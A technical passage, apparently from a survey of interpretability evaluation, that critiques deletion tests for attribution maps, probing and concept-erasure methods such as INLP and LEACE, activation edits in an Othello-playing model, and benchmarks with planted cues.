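An attribution map can be faithful to a network and still score badly on a test that involves retraining. Suppose each of two pixels reveals the label, and a network uses only the first. A faithful map highlights the first pixel. If a researcher deletes that pixel and retrains, the new network learns to use the second, so accuracy stays at 100% and the map gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant features can hide a fall in accuracy, and they measure accuracy at several levels of deletion so that the fall appears once all the copies are gone.

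They defend retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features. Four features carry a signal that determines the label, and all 16 carry a shared noise. They delete the features in the worst order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a least-squares model soon falls, so the bad ranking appears to score well. With retraining, accuracy holds until they start deleting the informative features.

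But the 12 features are suppressor variables. A least-squares model generally uses them to cancel the noise in the other four, so deleting them does disrupt the model. Both curves are correct. The curve without retraining shows what the original model relies on, and the curve with retraining shows which features carry information about the label.

### Class information in the shape of the hole

Retraining also lets the new network use the positions of the deleted pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. Deleting the pixels that a good map marks as important leaves a hole exactly where the object was, so a retrained network can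 get the answer from the hole's position.

To see how much this matters, they trained a network on the masks alone, which show where the deleted pixels were but contain no colours. They used images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, compared with 85% for the full images.

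Let x′ be the damaged image, M the mask and C the class. The information that the retrained network can use is

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask adds once the damaged image is known. If all the holes have the same colour, the damaged image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and the class information in the mask counts in full.

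This leak keeps accuracy high after deletion, which counts against a map when the test deletes the highest-scoring pixels first and in its favor when the test deletes the lowest-scoring pixels first. SmoothGrad on integrated gradients ranked last of four related methods when the test deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, but ranked first when it deleted the lowest-scoring ones. The leak may also partly explain why gradient maps did poorly against random deletion in ROAR, since random masks carry no class information.

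### Filling holes from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues make the deletions harder to see by replacing each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new pixel is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5, plus the noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together.

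They compared eight attribution methods and checked whether different versions of the test rank them alike, using Spearman's rank correlation.

| Versions compared | One fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
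| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now makes little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues leave it out and call the resulting test ROAD ("remove and debias"). ROAD scores the original network, which answers the objection in *GANMEX*. In their comparison, it took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

The neighbour average is still a reference, similar to a local blur. It suits scattered pixels because most of their neighbours are intact. Filling a large hole this way produces a smooth smear, which removes much more detail and probably looks less like an ordinary photograph.

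### Why blurry maps score well

The shape of the deleted region affects the score even when the shape contains no information about the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a workshop in 2026) compared two ways of deleting pixels at random from photographs of 200 bird species. One deletes scattered pixels, the other deletes a single rectangle, and neither uses the network.

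| Share deleted | Accuracy after deleting scattered pixels | Accuracy after deleting one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A random rectangle would look like an excellent attribution map if it were compared only with random pixels. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted more scattered pixels. VarGrad's 10.4% on ImageNet should therefore be compared with the result of deleting random regions of a similar shape, rather than random pixels.

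Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data-processing inequality it can't add information about the network. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion. With ROAD, it improved the score in 78 of 81. These counts include small differences, and the gains were largest on the bird photographs. The smoothness of the unprocessed maps also accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in their ROAR accuracy.

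They also prove that processing a map can improve its ROAR score while erasing all of the map's information about the network. In their example, an image has two independent pixels, and its label is the value of the first. A map that ranks the first pixel highest for every network gets the best possible score, because deleting that pixel leaves no information about the label.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) contains an earlier sign of this. Its proposed method did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, but caught up after the researchers smoothed its maps too.

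### Whether the tests agree

Deletion and insertion tests can rank methods in nearly opposite orders. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports both scores for ImageNet photographs. RISE and XRAI, which scores whole regions, had the highest insertion scores, at 0.50 and 0.40. DeepLIFT scored only 0.28 on insertion but shared the best deletion score, 0.014, while XRAI's 0.086 was among the worst. Across seven of the methods, the rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.75, calculated from the rounded averages. The scores vary a lot between photographs, so the exact correlation means little, but the two tests show no sign of agreement.

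*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) offers the explanation that insertion gives better scores to maps that spread over a large area, because they restore supporting details early, while deletion gives better scores to sharp maps that hit a few crucial spots. The paper argues for deletion because its first steps stay close to the original photograph, whereas the paper's insertion test starts from a black image. This argument is reasonable, but the paper's own method also does best on deletion.

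These tests can give very different results for the same method. Guided backpropagation beat gradient methods in Binder and colleagues' blurring tests, but in ROAR on ImageNet it did worse than both the plain gradient and random deletion.

Recent reviews have found no settled standard for evaluating attribution maps. *Unifying VXAI* sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and reports no consensus on which to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) addresses this with Meta-Rank, a benchmark that evaluates methods across several settings. This guards against results that hold for only one network or dataset, but it can't remove a bias that the settings share, such as the higher scores that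 both ROAR and ROAD give to blurry maps.

Agreement is also the wrong goal when two tests measure different things. Rong and colleagues point out that an attribution method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, which would improve its results only in a test that deletes the lowest-scoring pixels first.

### What a good deletion score supports

Without retraining, a good score supports the claim that replacing the highlighted pixels with a particular fill changes that network's output more than replacing other pixels with the same fill. The other pixels must form regions of similar size and shape, for example the same mask moved to a random position. If the result also holds for several fills, the network's unfamiliarity with the damaged images is a less likely explanation. With retraining, a good score supports a claim about the data, that the highlighted pixels carried information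 about the label that was hard to recover from the rest.

A poor score on a deletion test is harder to interpret. In a photograph of two sheep, deleting one may leave the class score unchanged because the other is enough, even if the network responds to both.

The weather study *GNN-VIEW* shows how to match controls to a claim. Its deletion test sets inputs to their training average and records how much the forecast changes. The researchers never deleted the forecast variable's own value at the target location six hours earlier, because the network copies that value directly to its output and any map that ranked it first would have looked faithful. They compared deleting inputs in the order given by integrated gradients with deleting them in random order and in order of their distance from the average. They also separately deleted each of 166 input fields, such as temperature at one altitude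 and time. Integrated gradients predicted the resulting changes better than distance from the average did.

That study used the climatological average as the reference for integrated gradients, and this average is probably close to the values that replaced the deleted inputs. The test therefore can't show that these maps are better than maps made with another reference. It does support the claim that they identify which inputs changed the forecast by departing from average conditions, which is a natural thing to want to know about a weather forecast.

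## Testing probes by changing the activations

Deleting part of an input can show whether a network relies on it. Similarly, deleting a property from the activations can show whether the network uses that property, if the output changes. A probe's accuracy doesn't show this, because networks also encode information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on data in which the probed property could not help with the task.

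### Properties that the task never needed

The networks had to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, Ravichander and colleagues kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this control dataset, so it can't help with any decision. They trained one network on this dataset and another on an equally large random sample of the full collection. They trained a probe on each network's activations to distinguish past from present tense in new sentences. No verb appeared in both the probe's training and test sentences, so it couldn't succeed by memorising verbs. Two further control datasets contained only singular subjects or only singular objects.

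The table gives the probes' accuracy for a network that averages its activations over the words. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Network trained on varied data | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across four types of network and three properties, holding the property constant never cost the probe more than 2.6 points.

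Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy on the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A network with random weights might preserve enough information to account for the remaining 11 points above chance.

They also tried an artificial task in which the second of two strings "follows" from the first if both begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, although these networks did the main task equally well. Apparently, training does not cause a network with spare capacity to discard irrelevant information.

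### Removal by projection

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a trained network uses a property by removing that property from the network's activations with iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Scale its weight vector to length 1 and call it w. Replace every activation r with r′ = r − (w·r)w, which has no component along w.
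3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and r = (2, 1), then w·r = 2 and r′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The old probe now gives every activation a score of zero. A new probe may still detect the property along another direction, so the method repeats the steps. If the property has many labels, the probe has a weight vector for each, and every round removes many directions.

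Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's last layer, where each activation holds 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Since the word was in BERT's input, BERT was right about 94% of the time before any change. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after removing the property |
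|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The clearest results are in the last two rows. A probe detects the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet removing this information doesn't reduce word-prediction accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information (12 tags) lowers that accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowers it by fewer than 5.

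Elazar and colleagues conclude more generally that probing accuracy doesn't correlate with importance for the task. They report a rank correlation of 8.5, evidently a percentage, which matches the 0.09 obtained by comparing probe accuracy with the word accuracy left after removal. But with only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. The reported correlation also doesn't account for the random control. If the properties are ranked by how much more damage their removal does than random removal, the correlation with probe accuracy is 0.58. That ranking is also flawed, because removing 738 random directions leaves so little accuracy that removing grammatical relations can't do much worse. The phrase boundary result does establish that a decodable property can have no effect at a given layer, but six properties are too few to show how often this happens.

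### Did the edit remove the right thing?

A second control tests whether the damage comes from losing the property itself. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% for parts of speech (12 tags) but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have removed other information too.

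The kind of mistake a network makes is also informative. In another version of the experiment, BERT had to fill in hidden words from their context. Removing part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy on conjunctions such as "and" from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Random removal left accuracy on conjunctions at 73%. In some sentences, BERT without part-of-speech information predicted "rotate" where the hidden word was "and", and "say" where it was "of". One would expect such errors from a network that has lost information about what kind of word belongs in the gap.

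The results also depend on the layer. In the same hidden-word version, removing phrase-boundary information from some middle layers did reduce accuracy, most clearly for phrase ends at layer 6. A null result at the last layer may therefore mean the network used the information earlier. When Elazar and colleagues kept the words visible and removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers may have recovered the tags from information stored in another form.

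### Erasing a property in one step

INLP often removes hundreds of directions because each probe finds only part of the property. *LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which computes a single edit directly from averages and covariances. The method relies on a theorem that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation.

One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. For any linear predictor and any convex loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error, the predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. If all classes share the same average activation, the predictor can do no better than one that gives the same answer for every input.

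Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance. Its formula is

r′ = r − W⁺PW(r − μ),

where μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that covaries with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from r.

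The earlier example shows how this helps. The activation is (s + n, n), and a linear probe's weights are proportional to (1, −1). Here, the property s is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise n has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Edit | Resulting activation | Share of the variation in s that a linear probe can predict |
|---|---|---|
| None | (s + n, n) | 100% |
| One round of INLP | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | 20% |
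| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | 0% |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 0% |

The first round of INLP removes the probe's direction. This differs from the direction in which the activation represents s, so some of s remains, mixed with n. The second round removes the rest of s but also destroys n. LEACE removes s and leaves n intact.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors and convex losses. Suppose an activation is a single number that is always 0 in one class, and −1, −1 or 2 with equal probability in the other. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee holds, but a nonlinear probe could separate the classes perfectly. Even the raw number, used as a score, gives an AUROC of 0.67, because a random member of the first class scores higher than a random member of the second two thirds of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5.

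*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with an edit that removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still predict part of speech more accurately than guessing. The two methods also gave different results for where the property matters most. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest at layer 11.

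Later layers can recover an erased property, so the same researchers also erased part-of-speech information at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations changed by the previous edits. They measured the language model's loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For comparison, they also tested SAL, an older erasure method with the same linear guarantee, and tried removing as many random directions as LEACE removes.

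| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on parts of speech, and attributes SAL's larger effect to collateral damage. Random removal rules out that any edit of this rank would have the same effect. But after LEACE, Pythia 12B does worse than a model that ignores context. Losing grammatical categories can't explain that, because a model without them could still use word frequencies. Some of LEACE's effect must therefore be damage to the rest of the computation too, so the size of the increase doesn't measure how much the model relies on parts of speech.

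### Correlated properties

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) make a stronger objection to using probes to remove concepts. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, they prove that a probe can use features of a correlated property even when the features of the intended property predict every label correctly.

They illustrate this with a network that predicts people's professions and whose activations also contain their gender. Each activation is (m, p), where m stands for profession and p for gender. Suppose the gender probe's training examples are (1, 1) and (−1, 3) for one gender and (−1, −1) and (1, −3) for the other. The sign of p alone classifies all four correctly, and the closest examples are 1 away from the boundary. A probe that weights m and p equally also classifies them correctly, and its closest examples are 1.41 away. Common training methods favour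 the larger distance, so they produce the probe that also uses profession.

Projecting out this probe's direction turns m into (m − p)/2. A profession classifier that used only m, and so ignored gender, now gives 0 for the person at (1, 1) and 2 for the person at (1, −3), although both have the same profession feature. The edit, which was meant to remove dependence on gender, has made this classifier depend on it.

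Kumar and colleagues checked this on trained networks. Much like Ravichander and colleagues, they trained the main classifier on data in which the property was constant, so that it could not use the property. Removing the property should then leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged. In one test, the classifier had to detect contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data used for removal, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

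Someone who applied amnesic probing here would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used negation. Stopping the removal earlier doesn't reliably help. In an artificial dataset where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to fall in the seventh round of removal. By then, changing the unwanted property in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than it had before any removal.

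Comparing with random directions wouldn't catch this error either, because random directions rarely coincide with the features the classifier needs. Kumar and colleagues recommend a better check, which is to apply the removal method to a classifier known not to use the property.

LEACE doesn't train a probe, but correlation still affects it. Its guarantee requires the average of each activation to be the same for both genders, so if professions differ by gender, erasing gender also changes the activations that encode profession. Suppose m stands for profession and p for gender, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and they agree for 80% of people. LEACE then turns m into m − 0.6p, which gives men and women in the same profession different scores. The effect can be small in practice. In a test on real biographies, erasing gender with LEACE lowered a profession classifier's accuracy from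 79.3% to 77.3%. A later method, SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also examines, keeps the same linear guarantee while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label.

### Changing the board in an Othello network

A researcher can also write new information into the activations and predict how the output should change. In the best-known example, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by enclosing them. The transcripts contained only lists of moves, such as "C4", which the model learned to continue. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

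Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% to 29% for linear probes on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the random network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because the discs were labelled by colour. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. To get the disc's colour from this, a probe must combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do that, much as it can't detect the earlier property that depends on whether two numbers differ. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty",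 linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses this representation by changing one square at a time. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board across 1,000 positions, counting the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

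| Edit | Errors per position, disc changes owner | Errors per position, disc removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient steps using a nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding the linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

This is stronger evidence that the network uses the information than a drop in accuracy would be, because almost any damage to a network can lower its accuracy. Here the new predictions had to match a specific set of moves determined by the rules of Othello. The experiment compared the edit only with no edit. A random edit of the same size would have been a useful addition, although it is hard to see how one could produce the right moves for the altered board in position after position.

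The experiment shows that changing the board representation changes the network's moves, but the network may also have other ways to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where they found the complete board. They suspect that simpler circuits suffice when few squares are empty. But editing the board representation in late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors on average, so they hypothesise that several circuits operate in parallel.

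### Two copies of the same information

Removal experiments can miss parallel circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny system that copies an input X to A and B and outputs Y = 1 if either is 1. Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a researcher removes the information in A by setting it to 0, the output still equals X because B still carries it, and the same happens if they set only B to 0. Someone who removed one copy at a time would conclude that the system uses neither, although setting both to 0 makes the output 0 for every input.

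When an edit has no effect, the network may not use the information, or it may have a second copy of it. Setting A to 1 helps tell these cases apart. All four explanations in the table predict the unedited outputs perfectly.

| Explanation | X = 0, set A to 1 | X = 0, set B to 1 | X = 1, set A to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
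| Observed output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As before, setting A to 1 while X is 0 rules out "Y = B", and it also rules out "Y = A and B". Setting A to 0 while X is 1 leaves the output unchanged, which rules out "Y = A". Removing A looked uninformative by itself, but it now shows that B can produce the output without A.

In a real network, nobody has a complete list of copies or candidate explanations. Erasing a property at every layer removes more copies than editing one layer, but the Pythia results suggest it can also do more damage.

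### The baseline for an edit

Editing an activation requires choosing a replacement value, just as attribution requires choosing a reference input. In the two-copy system, the choice of replacement value determines how important A appears to be.

| A replaced with | Share of outputs that still equal X |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| Its value for a randomly chosen input | 75% |

The average of A is 1/2, a value the system never normally receives, so the result of using it would depend on how the system handles fractions. Projection can cause a similar problem in real networks, since INLP sets the component along a direction to zero even though it might always lie between 4 and 6 in ordinary activations. LEACE sets the part that covaries with the property to its average, which is usually a milder change. Taking the value from another real input, as Huang and Chang did with their image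 patches, gives a realistic component, but it may not fit the rest of the activation.

Edits also need a comparison condition, and a random direction can be too weak a comparison. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, for example, Henry (2026) studied 29 language models and 17 concepts. For each concept, Henry took the direction between the average activations of sentences that express the concept and those of matched sentences that don't. Removing this direction reduced the separation between the two groups by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In each of 472 combinations of model and concept, removing the concept's direction reduced the separation more than removing any of ten random directions.

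As Henry notes, 0.07% is about what chance would give. A random direction in a space of d dimensions contains on average 1/d of an activation's squared length, so with d around 1,400, removing it changes very little. The concept's direction is the one along which the two groups' averages differ, so removing it was almost certain to bring them closer. Henry calls the direction causal on this evidence, but the experiment measures separation within the activations and doesn't show that the model's output depends on the concept.

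A more demanding control would change the activations by the same amount, for instance by removing the direction of an unrelated property that is equally easy to decode. Another of Henry's experiments shows how much a matched control can matter. Concept directions rotate from layer to layer, and Henry expected edits to work best just after the rotation stops. Edits there outperformed edits at the layer with the greatest separation in 341 of 493 cases. They outperformed edits at other layers of similar depth in only 263 of 493, which is no better than chance.

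## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

The system that copied X to A and B was easy to judge because we knew how it worked. Nobody knows this for a trained network, so a strange reading has two possible causes. If a saliency map of an X-ray highlights one corner, the method may be wrong, or the network may really rely on that corner. *Unifying VXAI* points out that people can't tell these cases apart by looking, and that a sensible-looking map is no safer, because a faulty method can hide a network's faults. Researchers can instead build the data or the network so that only certain features can matter, then check whether the method finds them.

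### Forcing a network to use a watermark

A network may ignore a planted cue, so planting one isn't enough to establish the right answer. In an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) compared attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs for which the relative importance of features was supposedly known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network trained to classify backgrounds could ignore the objects in front, even where the objects also matched the label. They found a similar flaw in a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds whose backgrounds always matched the label. A network trained on it did well with the animal alone, the background alone or both, so the correct map was unknown.

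Their solution is to remove the existing link between photographs and labels before adding a new one. They take photographs of two bird species and keep each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original photograph then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the labels are random and this limit is 50%. Next, they add a watermark to every photograph whose new label is positive. A network that does much better than 50% must be using the watermark, since the probability of guessing at least 95% of 200 such labels correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

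The network may also classify a photograph as negative because it has no watermark, so the place where the watermark would have been counts as a correct answer too.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on two easily confused species and one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured the share of total absolute attribution inside the altered region. This share should be close to 100%.

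SHAP did best, with an average score of 69%. The altered region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would score about 40%, which puts SHAP roughly halfway between chance and a perfect score. None of the five methods tested, which included plain gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME, consistently came close to 100%. They often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also assigned more attribution to more visible watermarks, although people need the most help with the faint ones.

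This measure somewhat underrates noisy maps. Suppose the altered region covers 10% of the pixels, each with a score of 5, and every other pixel has a score of 1. The region has only 36% of the total score, even though a viewer would see it immediately.

When r is above 0.5, both the bird and the watermark carry information about the label. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to calculate how much credit the watermark should get. Suppose accuracy is 0.5 with neither, 1 with the watermark (with or without the bird), and a with the bird alone. Adding the watermark first raises accuracy by 0.5, and adding it second raises it by 1 − a. The average gain is (1.5 − a)/2, and dividing it by the total gain of 0.5 gives the watermark's share of the credit, 1.5 − a. Since a is at most r, this share should be at least 1.5 − r, which is 70% for r = 0.8.

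SHAP's scores fell as r rose for watermarks, as they should, but showed no such trend for the other alterations. This is weaker evidence against the methods than the coin-toss experiment, because the target divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, while each map divides up a network's output for one image.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which some language networks use to average their activations over the words of a text. Many people interpret these weights as the importance of each word. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, the network could reach its accuracy of over 97% only by using the articles. But the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

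The attention weights may still accurately show which positions the network used. This network reads the whole review in both directions before it applies attention, so its activation for "beer" can already contain information about the article before it. But a user who reads the weights as a ranking of words would be misled.

### Cues that nobody suspects

A user who already suspects a watermark doesn't need a map, because they can more easily add or remove the watermark and see whether the prediction changes. Maps would be more valuable if they revealed cues that nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such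 as the hands of children before puberty.

They also measured whether each network relied on the cue by adding it to images that the network had put in other classes and counting how often the network switched to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

The table shows how similar the maps were for the hand X-rays with the hospital tag, measured by SSIM. The first two rows compare each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag.

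| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks on untagged images, with each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The tag stands out in all four methods' maps of networks that rely on it (first row), but it also stands out in maps of networks that don't (second row). For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better with the normal network (0.76) than with the spurious one (0.71). A bright tag is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on it. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

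The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. If the two networks give similar maps, the user will have no warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal an unknown cue. Yet they describe an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so by that standard three of the four methods gave rather different maps for the two networks. Interpreting this difference also requires the SSIM between two normal networks trained from different random starting weights, which may be just as low. Even if the difference were clear, the user wouldn't know to look for a tag, because the tag isn't in the images.

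Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend networks for classifying dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For networks that relied on spurious cues, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about these cues. So the maps made people less confident but didn't lead them to reject the networks.

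Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that maps contain more information about unknown cues than people can see. For each of three cues, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They trained a classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind to tell from a single map which kind had produced it, then tested it on maps from the other 30 of each kind, where chance accuracy is 50%.

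| Planted cue | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on images of the cue's class without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9% | 83.7% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 90.1% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 85.7% |

So a map can reveal that a network relies on a stripe even when the image has no stripe. But the classifier is in effect a probe trained on maps instead of activations, so its accuracy shows only that the information is decodable. It learned from 140 networks with known labels, and someone who doesn't suspect the cue wouldn't have those labels.

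Cardozo and colleagues also report that maps of pure noise score between 0.965 and 0.996 on the three similarity measures from the earlier study, nearly the same as ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues, however, found an SSIM below 0.00023 for two images of random noise. The difference probably comes from how the maps were scaled. If the values in the maps are tiny, the constants C₁ and C₂ dominate the SSIM formula, and any two maps have an SSIM near 1. The objection may therefore not apply to the results in the first table, but it shows why papers should report an SSIM alongside the SSIM of unrelated maps computed in the same way.

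### Shapes on a correlated background

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses images of 64 by 64 pixels containing a T or an L made of four square blocks, like Tetris pieces. In the simplest task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right. The second task uses the same shapes but multiplies the background's values instead of adding to them. In the third, the shape can appear anywhere and in four orientations. In the fourth, every image has both shapes, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

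Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise at every pixel, noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels have similar values, and ordinary photographs. With smoothed noise, a network can estimate the noise under the T from the pixels just outside it, then subtract that noise to detect the shape more easily. This makes the outside pixels suppressor variables, and Clark and colleagues follow Haufe's criterion in counting any attribution to them as an error. With independent noise, the pixels outside the shapes don't help, so the dispute over suppressors doesn't arise.

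One of the benchmark's measures is the share of attribution that falls on the shapes. It doesn't penalise a map for leaving out part of a shape, which is sensible because the network may need only part of the shape. The score expected by chance varies between tasks. The two fixed shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, or 12.5%, and slightly more once their edges are softened. The movable shape is thinner and covers 64 pixels, or 1.6%, so the same score can be poor on one task and excellent on another.

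Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with four maps that ignore the network: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. They used three kinds of network and required a test accuracy of at least 80%. Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random numbers or edge detectors. Failing to beat random numbers is worse than losing to an edge detector, since the outline of a shape is often the sharpest thing on a smooth background. The maps also differed greatly between kinds of network trained on the same task, so a user can't assume that a map of one network describes another.

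### Equations as the answer key

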